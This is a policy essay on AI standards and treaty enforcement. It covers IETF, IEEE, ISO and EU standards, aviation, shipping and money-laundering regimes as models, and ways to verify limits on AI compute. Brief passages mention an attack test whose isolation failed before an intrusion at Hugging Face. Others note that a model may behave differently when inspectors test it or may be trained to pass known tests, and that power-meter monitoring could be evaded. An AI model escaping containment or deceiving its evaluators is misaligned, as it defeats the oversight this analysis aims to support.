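The IETF's work on crawlers shows that even a fairly modest AI standard can stall. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter tasks a working group with defining a vocabulary for publishers to state how AI developers may use their content, and ways to attach those statements to web pages. It does not address how to make developers obey them.

The group's last call on the vocabulary ended on 18 September 2025 without consensus, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a later meeting. The minutes of that meeting (IETF, 2026) confirm that the group had removed many of the disputed terms by March 2026. In April participants were still discussing how detailed the preferences should be, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). The target for both documents was August 2026. A new draft published that month,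 Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), carried a notice that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus. There is no finished standard yet. This doesn't fit well with Mueller and Yoo's claim that private bodies can keep up with AI, although a legislature might have taken longer.

Work on agents is at an earlier stage. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* proposes letting agents find and work with one another, have their own identities, and receive access tokens that permit only particular operations. Such tokens would be a useful safety measure inside an interoperability standard, because a token that lets an agent read a calendar would not also let it move money.

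On 23 July 2026 supporters met in Vienna to discuss forming a working group. Hayes's *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* reported strong support for a group but a vote of 124 to 38 against its initial scope. It also said that the IETF had chartered the group, which was premature. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe the results as non-binding until participants confirm them on the mailing list. The news site Forkast reported that the IETF declined at the same IETF meeting to charter a separate group on how agents find one another, despite broad industry support and twelve existing drafts.

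The US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which covers security and identity as well as interoperability. NIST cannot compel companies to adopt whatever the initiative produces. Such standards are clearly needed. An agent-identity group at the W3C, which develops web standards, starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to verify who controls an agent or what it is allowed to do.

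The IEEE has finished more of its AI standards. Under IEEE 7000, published in 2021, engineers identify the values of the people a system affects, turn those values into design requirements, and record how they did so. IEEE 7001 sets out levels of transparency for different audiences, including users and accident investigators. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design for autonomous systems. Cihon singled it out in 2019, when it was still a draft, because it was expected to include procedures for measuring and certifying whether a system fails safely. The IEEE has also standardised robustness tests for image-recognition services, where engineers can more easily agree on what counts as a mistake. Good figures are lacking on how many companies use these standards.

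ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has the clearest route to certification. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes companion standards on how to assess an AI system's impact and what auditors must know. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024 and Anthropic followed in January 2025, but there are no good worldwide figures like those for ISO 14001.

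A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risk, but the company largely decides how much risk to accept. A developer that misjudged the danger could therefore be certified and still run a badly isolated attack test. Outsiders also have trouble examining the standard, which cost 199 Swiss francs in 2025. Mueller and Yoo criticise the price and object that independent experts must usually take part through a national body. Since 2017 the ISO/IEC committee has issued dozens of AI standards, mostly on management and terminology. In 2019 Cihon found that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations taking part in the committee's American counterpart.

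None of these standards caps the training of frontier models or prescribes how a developer must contain them during attack tests.

### American and Chinese engineers

Rivalry between the United States and China reached technical bodies long before AI. In 2003 China announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. The encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers would have had to get it through selected Chinese companies. Intel threatened to stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China, and the American government objected. In April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

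China then proposed WAPI as an international standard through ISO and IEC. In 2006 their members rejected it in favour of the IEEE's rival design, and Chinese officials accused the IEEE of unfair tactics. From 2009 China required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI, so manufacturers sold phones there that supported both standards. Compatibility kept the IEEE's standard dominant worldwide, but a government with a large market could still require devices sold there to support a second one.

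Countries would be under even less pressure to agree on safety standards. An American model and a Chinese model can exchange messages even if their developers tested them in completely different ways, so the two countries could keep separate standards indefinitely.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist. The US-based IEEE responded by barring Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals, though they could still take part in its standards work. Chinese academics protested, and some cut ties with the IEEE. It lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American companies remained unsure whether they could discuss technology with Huawei at standards meetings until a new rule allowed it in June 2020.

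The episode showed how quickly one government's trade policy can disrupt an international technical body, even when its members want to carry on. Such disruption could be harder to avoid in AI safety, because some of the information is dangerous. Engineers could not publish everything needed to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so an open mailing list would be a poor place to write a standard for such tests.

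Engineers often cooperate despite their governments' rivalry. The IETF held an early session on agent protocols in Shenzhen, China, in March 2026, according to its slides (2026). Von Ingersleben-Seip found in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023) that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily worked together on technical AI standards, while governments were much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

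She attributes the difference to who takes part, what they discuss and what each side can gain or lose. Her empirical test was preliminary, and these three factors tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Engineers might become as uncooperative as diplomats if they had to decide which country's most advanced models were too dangerous to train.

Governments also influence their engineers' work. Zhu describes AI standardisation in China as led by companies but guided by the state, which encourages the work early on and supervises it later. Companies have commercial motives as well. Cihon cites an estimate that the American company Qualcomm held about 15% of patents for 5G mobile networks and Chinese companies about 10%, so the choice of design affected who would collect royalties. Mueller and Yoo recount a Wall Street Journal report that when a Huawei candidate ran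 in an election at the main 5G standards body, representatives of other Chinese companies had to prove they had voted as expected.

American and Chinese engineers could probably agree on the technical parts of a standard for containing attack tests, such as how to isolate a computer and how to check that the isolation works. Deciding which models need containment is a political question because it would limit what each country's companies could do, and neither government is likely to leave that decision to a working group.

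## How can a technical standard be made binding on states?

Governments often let engineers write a standard and then give it legal force. They can put it into national law or a treaty, or refuse to trade with countries that ignore it. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on what AI could borrow from older institutions, treats industry standards as a foundation for domestic regulation and international agreements.

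### Standards that fill in a law

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the details at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, companies that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

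A company may ignore the standard if it shows in some other way that it complies with the law. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law covers any company that sells such systems in the EU, wherever it is based, but places no obligations on governments outside the EU.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, shows a second deadline of August 2026, with delivery expected in the second half of that year. Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, the size of the committee that had to reach consensus, and requirements that no international standard yet covered.

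In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their process for adopting standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) explains that if a draft did well in its public consultation, they would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reported complaints that the faster process weakened the principle of consensus. These complaints are reasonable, since companies could be following a standard before anyone had answered the objections to it.

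One of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, more than three years after the Commission's request.

The late standards also delayed the law. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the standards had to be ready first. But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions lobbying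 by large technology companies and concerns in Washington, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason.

### Trade law and the sardine case

Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a member that sets compulsory technical rules for a product must base them on the relevant international standard, if there is one, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's purpose. This can give a voluntary standard considerable force. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. A voluntary international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines", and the EU had to change its law. If it had refused, the WTO could have authorised Peru to raise tariffs on European goods.

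The agreement would do much less for AI safety, because it limits how states regulate without requiring them to regulate. A country with no rules on containing AI agents would not violate it. Its rules are for goods, but a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. Enforcement has also weakened because the United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body. The body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing.

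### When silence counts as consent

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, keeps its technical standards in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its council of 36 states can adopt or amend an annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after three months, or longer if the council chooses, unless a majority of member states object. No parliament has to ratify it. A state that cannot or will not comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ.

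ICAO audits national aviation regulators and publishes the results, but it leaves penalties to other governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can ban a country's airlines if its regulator falls short. China and the EU have related policies. After the FAA downgraded Mexico's regulator in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the downgrade ended in September 2023.

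The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a similar procedure after its earlier one failed. Under the 1960 convention on ship safety, an amendment needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. States adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping. If a state ignores the rules, foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away, and they treat ships from countries outside the convention no better.

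States can refuse a change under both procedures, but a government that does nothing is counted as accepting it, and governments do nothing about most technical amendments.

### A blacklist without a treaty

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and its recommendations create no legal duty, but its assessors grade nearly every country on them, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst. Banks elsewhere then check payments from those countries more closely or stop handling them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

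Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

FATF has less influence over the strongest countries. Foreign banks can stop doing business with a small country, but they can hardly stop dealing in dollars. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, though one such grade is not enough to put a country on a list. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

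| Route | What triggers the obligation | What non-compliance costs |
|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Selling a covered AI system in the EU | Fines and loss of the market |
| WTO agreement | A state's decision to regulate a product | A trade dispute, and possibly tariffs |
| ICAO annexes | A council vote, unless most states object | Limits on the country's airlines abroad |
| IMO amendments | A set date, unless enough states object | Detained or rejected ships |
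| FATF recommendations | Nothing legal; assessors grade almost everyone | Scarcer and costlier foreign banking |

### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues combine the aviation, shipping and banking models in a scheme called jurisdictional certification. (Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to follow the resulting rules.) A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the states that meet them, rather than individual companies. Each state would write the standards into its own law, and its regulator would license and inspect developers. The organization would check that the law matched the standards and that the regulator could enforce it.

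The paper sketches three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or release a model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the training data, methods and hardware to the regulator in advance. Companies that train large models would also need a licence to operate, which would depend on their security and record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The MIRI treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas under this scheme regulators would start reviewing models at that threshold.

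The scheme leaves inspections to national regulators mainly so that a laboratory's secrets stay with its own government. An international inspector inside a leading laboratory might learn valuable methods and pass them to a rival country. A state that could not afford an expert regulator could ask the organization to inspect its companies, but the state would still impose any penalties itself.

Members would refuse to import goods that had uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains, and could refuse to export AI chips to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would then risk losing its own certificate.

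The import ban looks harder to apply now than it did in 2023. Companies use AI to write software for all kinds of products, and a carmaker can't easily find out which model a supplier's supplier used. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. A realistic ban would probably cover AI services and chips but not cars, which would weaken the penalty for losing certification.

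A national regulator may also be too close to the companies it inspects. The FAA, which grades other countries' regulators, let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator could likewise pass every audit of its laws and staffing and still defer to its country's most important company. The Boeing case also shows the benefit of having many regulators, since China did not have to wait for the FAA and grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did.

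As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. ICAO contributed to this fall, but so did jet engines, radar and better navigation. The scheme would also exclude military AI and other systems that states build for sensitive purposes.

### If a leading AI state stays out

A state has reason to join if access to certified markets is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Suppose certification costs a country $2 billion a year and protects $6 billion of its AI companies' annual profits, of which $5 billion comes from one large member. The country gains $4 billion a year by staying. If the large member leaves, certification protects only $1 billion, so the country has reason to leave too, which gives others less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues warn that the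 departure of a few key markets could set off this kind of cascade and would at least weaken the scheme.

If the United States never joined, members would have to give up the American models and cloud services that many of their companies depend on. This would hurt them quickly, while American developers would keep their large home market. Members could withhold the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, but the United States could retaliate. The most likely result is an exemption for American AI, which would defeat the standard's purpose. In Microsoft's collection, the political scientist Julia Morse concludes that institutions like these have needed leaders with the expertise to develop standards and the market power to enforce them, and that the United States has most often been that leader.

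Members could manage more easily without Chinese AI services, but excluding China would put little new pressure on it. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Chinese developers have a large home market. Many publish their models for anyone to download, so an import ban would do little to limit their use.

One remedy would be to certify individual companies from uncertified countries. An American developer could then accept inspections and sell to member countries even if its government stayed out. Trager and colleagues allow for making trade conditional on company inspections, but warn that this might make certification less attractive to states. A government has less reason to join if its companies can already sell to member countries.

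The scheme is therefore much better at spreading a rule that the leading AI states already accept than at getting them to accept one. It could stop smaller countries from becoming havens for risky work, as FATF tries to do for money laundering. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and expanding, which could work if the group included at least one market that the others could not do without.

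Trade law would probably allow the restrictions. Trager and colleagues cite WTO exceptions for protecting life, health and essential security, provided members don't discriminate arbitrarily. They are less sure that these exceptions cover restrictions based on how a product is made, which this scheme would need.

### Two hybrid proposals

*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025), by Bayer, an academic in Budapest, suggests that the EU should lead the founding of a new body. Bayer compared the IEEE, the IAEA, the WTO and ICANN, which oversees internet domain names through contracts. She found that the fast, flexible bodies tend to lack power, while the powerful ones tend to be slow and political. Her proposed organisation would include states, companies, researchers and civil society, and deal only with catastrophic risks. States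 could veto its basic standards but not its technical enforcement, and crisis teams could meet within hours.

Bayer would enforce the rules through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model over the internet. Providers of high-risk models would register their APIs, perhaps under a new internet domain, .aiapi, and could lose their registration if they broke the rules. She argues that this avoids the need for state coercion, but a registry has power only if customers or cloud companies refuse unregistered services, and somebody would have to compel them to refuse. ICANN would also be reluctant to help. Its bylaws forbid it from regulating the services that use domain names, and in 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to shut down Russia's .ru domain.

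Bayer acknowledges that developers could get around the system by using unregistered APIs or private systems. Private systems are a serious gap, because the Hugging Face breach began inside OpenAI with a model that no customer could use.

The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, and the IEEE take a more cautious approach in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). They propose a neutral technical body to identify the most widely accepted standards, and a Global AI Observatory with registries of incidents, new applications, each system's testing history, and the origins of data and models. Independent assessors would check systems, and developers would get free tools for testing and auditing them. The fifth part of the framework would have "limited enforcement powers" and might issue a "technology passport" so that a system assessed in one country would not need a full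 assessment in another.

The framework doesn't specify these powers and, by its own account, leaves countless questions open. It would be more useful as a source of information for a certification scheme than as a substitute for one. For instance, an auditor could compare the incident registry with a regulator's own files and ask why an accident in the registry was missing from the files.

### An isolation standard, from draft to audit

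Suppose states already have an AI treaty with technical annexes like those of the Chicago Convention, and want a rule on isolating AI agents during attack tests. Engineers at the IEEE or the IETF draft the standard. It requires that test computers have no route to outside networks, that all messages between agents be recorded, and that independent testers try to break out before the real test begins. If isolation fails, the developer must stop the test and report the failure within 72 hours. Drafting the standard might take 18 months, though this is optimistic given that TLS 1.3 took nearly five years.

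The treaty's council then decides which models the standard applies to. It adopts the standard as an annex by a two-thirds vote, and three months pass without a majority objecting. One state notifies the others that it will allow monitored internet connections during tests. The other members must decide whether to accept this difference or refuse to certify the state.

Each state now puts the annex into national law. Its legislature bans unlicensed attack tests on the listed models, sets fines, and authorises a regulator to write the detailed rules. This takes a year. Later changes to the annex will be quicker because the regulator can update its rules without a new statute, although some constitutions do not allow a law to adopt future versions of a foreign text automatically.

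A year later, auditors visit the regulator. They compare the law with the annex, check whether the staff know how to test a computer's isolation, and read the files on a sample of licensed tests. They find that the regulator has approved ten tests but inspected only one, and give it six months to improve. If it doesn't, the state loses its certificate and members stop selling it AI chips.

The steps up to the first audit take 45 months. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI in 2026, the company would have had to stop its tests in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That requirement would have taken effect only if the staff who saw the first signs had recognised them as a failure of isolation. Auditors arriving a year later could at most have found that a report was missing.

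### Keeping up with AI

ICAO has estimated that a new standard takes about two years on average from proposal to adoption. Compliance can take longer. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, and ICAO's council adopted a rule on tracking aircraft in November 2015, but airlines did not have to follow it until November 2018. After the attacks of September 2001, the IMO took 15 months to adopt new security rules for ships and ports, and they took effect in July 2004.

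AI advances faster than standards are made. METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a leading model when the Commission requested its AI standards in May 2023. By May 2026, two months before EN 18286 was adopted, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found a doubling time of a little over four months on a stricter version of METR's measure. At roughly that pace, task length would double nearly six times in ICAO's two years.

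Some rules become obsolete faster than others. A requirement to disconnect test computers from the internet could stay sensible for years, but a compute threshold becomes outdated much faster as training methods improve. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators might not hear of an improvement, since the company that developed it would want to keep it secret.

A treaty can make some rules easier to change than others by putting them in separate documents. The main text would hold the basic duties, such as the duty to contain dangerous tests, and changing it would require ratification. The annexes would hold the technical requirements, which the council could amend unless enough states objected. Numbers and lists of covered models could go in a manual below the annexes. ICAO keeps its detailed instructions on dangerous cargo in a manual of this kind. On 22 February 2016, its council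 banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect less than six weeks later, on 1 April.

The disadvantage is that a few officials could impose costly changes that no legislature had voted on, and governments might refuse to join a treaty that allowed this. A powerful industry could also persuade the council to use the same quick procedures to weaken a rule. To guard against that, the treaty could let experts tighten a limit within weeks, subject to later reversal by the council, but require a two-thirds vote and a long notice period to loosen one.

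## How could an institution check that states comply?

A government that had promised to limit its AI would declare its large data centres and the work they do. Other governments would then have to check that the declaration was true and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides this into four checks. Inspectors must confirm which models, data and code ran on the declared chips, test whether these obey the rules, look for unexplained work inside known data centres, and search for undeclared data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so all four need to be strong.

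Most proposals focus on chips, which are harder to copy and hide than data or algorithms. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, adds that frontier training needs enormous computing power, and that the amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

### How large a violation would inspectors have to find?

The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in training. The time needed on one chip is

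10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 29,000 days. A thousand chips would finish in 29 days, or in about 12 days at the higher speed that MIRI's researchers assume.

A training run of this size can use little power. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of MIRI's limit. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the run used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than a large supermarket can use.

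Better algorithms make compliance harder to check. If they keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, the same result will take about 3,200 chip-days in two years (100 chips running for 32 days) and about 360 chip-days in four. The sixteen chips that MIRI's draft would let anyone own without monitoring could then do the work in about three weeks.

In two years, a training run just under a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To cover the same models, the treaty would have to lower its threshold ninefold, and inspectors would have to find clusters a ninth of the size. These figures assume that efficiency improves threefold each year. If it only doubled each year, matching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today would still take only about 7,200 chip-days in two years.

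Ansari describes other ways capability can grow without a large new training run. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A small model can learn from a large one's answers, and a model can perform better if it computes for longer before answering. Ansari concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting their thresholds and eventually also test what models can do. A fixed threshold would still catch developers at the frontier, who use far more than the minimum, but it would become steadily worse at preventing anyone from gaining a particular capability.

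### What each method can show

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table also covers methods that rely on people.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade data and chip registers | How many chips a state should have | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Trade data now, a full register soon |
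| Satellites and electricity use | Large buildings and heavy loads | Small sites, and the purpose of the load | Now, for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and how they are connected | What happens after the inspectors leave | Now |
| External sensors and traffic recorders | Work that does not match the declaration | Sites that nobody has declared | Early tests and designs |
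| Chips that report on their own use | How much computation a chip has done | Chips without the feature | Years away |
| Re-running part of a computation | Whether declared work produced the declared model | Undeclared work | Still in research |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Hidden projects, and what they are for | Small, loyal teams | Now, but with uncertain results |

### Counting and locating chips

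Few factories make advanced chips, so officials could register each new chip before it was sold. Finding chips already in use is harder. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and surprise inspections.

Once a register exists, inspectors can often detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips and secretly moves 1,000 of them, enough for the 29-day run. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the state has a million chips, the same diversion is only 0.1% of the total, and inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of detection. The method assumes that the register is complete and that inspectors can recognise a genuine chip.

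Smugglers could keep chips off the register or move them after sale. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Software could help inspectors track chips after sale. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system could run on a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

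Even a complete record of where the world's chips are would not show who was using them. Chinese companies, for example, can rent chips in other countries, and the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on such rentals on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Power use

Governments can look for data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists satellite and thermal images, electricity patterns, customs records and financial intelligence among the methods a state can use alone. These methods work best on very large sites. Electricity use by itself cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

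A power meter inside the data centre could reveal more. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so their power use dips by roughly 30% about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector for this pattern, but the study used synthetic data, and the detector has not yet been tested on a real data centre. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand to protect the electricity grid could also make the pattern harder to detect.

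*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor that sat outside a real chip and measured the chip's electric current. Kimpson first recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, then flagged any readings that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9% of the periods of undeclared training, including training disguised in several ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

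These results are impressive for a single chip running a small model. But at the same false-alarm rate, inspectors who monitored 1,000 chips separately would get about 110 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on the first recording. If the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a power reading cannot rule out. For the A100, an older Nvidia chip, the worst case was 116% of the capacity available for the declared kind of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The worst case fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions.

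Even 5.9% could matter at a large site. If that share held for a data centre with 20,000 of the chips in the earlier calculation, it would leave room for the work of 1,180 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 days. This is an upper limit and nobody has shown that a cheat could reach it, but it suggests that an institution will need other methods as well as power meters.

### Inspectors, recorders and chips that report

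Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count its chips, compare serial numbers with a register and trace the cables. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could also check compliance with the isolation standard for attack tests, because they can see whether a test computer is cabled to an outside network. But visits take a lot of staff, and inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

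Most governments have few people who could do this work. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal body for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

Devices could monitor compliance between inspectors' visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record all traffic between a group of chips and the outside world, so that inspectors could later compare it with the state's declaration. The gateway is so far only a schematic design.

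The chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if this took only five and a half years in total, the computation needed for a given result would fall more than 400-fold in that time if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

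A government can also take apart the chips it holds. Ansari thinks the meters can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. A hidden flaw that a manufacturer builds into every chip is a greater danger, and China would have obvious reasons to worry about such a flaw in meters designed in the United States.

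### Checking what a computation was for

To prove what a training run produced, a developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results with the saved copies. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take only modest computing power, about 290 chip-days, or three days on 100 chips.

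Re-running declared work would not reveal a second, undeclared run on other chips, so inspectors would also need to check that the declared work accounted for all the time the chips were busy. Ansari rates these methods as still needing research, partly because nobody has yet developed a procedure that is both efficient and provably secure.

### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. For a team of ten, it is about 10%. In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest.

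Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the most readily available methods, because they need little new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, which shows why such people matter. But Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. An international body that relied on the US government for such reports could therefore receive none, even if the government was honest.

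### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors need to see a lot of sensitive information. Much of it is worth stealing, especially finished models and training methods. Customers' data is private, and some data centres do military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, calls this conflict between inspection and secrecy the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political problem for some agreements.

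The main proposal is for two governments to verify a data centre's hardware and software before anyone uses it, then guard it together. A developer would send in an encrypted model or training record. The computers would run an agreed check and release only the result, such as whether a training run had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, so no inspector would see the model itself. Other data centres would need simple devices that supplied trustworthy records for these checks.

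This would greatly reduce what inspectors could steal, but both governments would still have to believe that the shared computers had no hidden features. Choosing the tests is also difficult, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, but withholding them may lead a government to suspect that the other side is using the tests to look for secrets.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including rapid algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but expect states to be able to get round the technical methods until research advances substantially. The Oxford, RAND and MIRI reports share some authors,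 so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

Engineers from both countries would probably have to develop the equipment together, since neither government is likely to install a monitoring device that only the other had designed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, also examines how the two countries could develop methods that both trust.

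### Why some rules are easier to check than others

A limit on training size is the easiest of the major AI rules to check, because computation takes chips, electricity and time. Inspectors can estimate all three without judging whether a model is safe. The difficulty is making sure they have found every large group of chips.

To check a rule about a model's behaviour, inspectors need access to the model and an agreed test. The model may act differently when they test it. Inspectors must also confirm that it is the same model the developer uses. Baker and colleagues explain that testing public products is not enough, because it reveals nothing about models used only inside a company or government, and a dishonest developer might recognise the testers.

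A rule on deployment is easier to check when the deployment is large. A service with millions of users needs many chips, so inspectors could find it and re-run a sample of its answers to see whether they came from the declared model. A stolen or published model might run on a few chips in an office. Baker and colleagues mostly limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and accept that small deployments could also be dangerous. Attack tests like OpenAI's may also be too small for these methods, so checking them would depend more on inspectors, records and staff willing to report problems.

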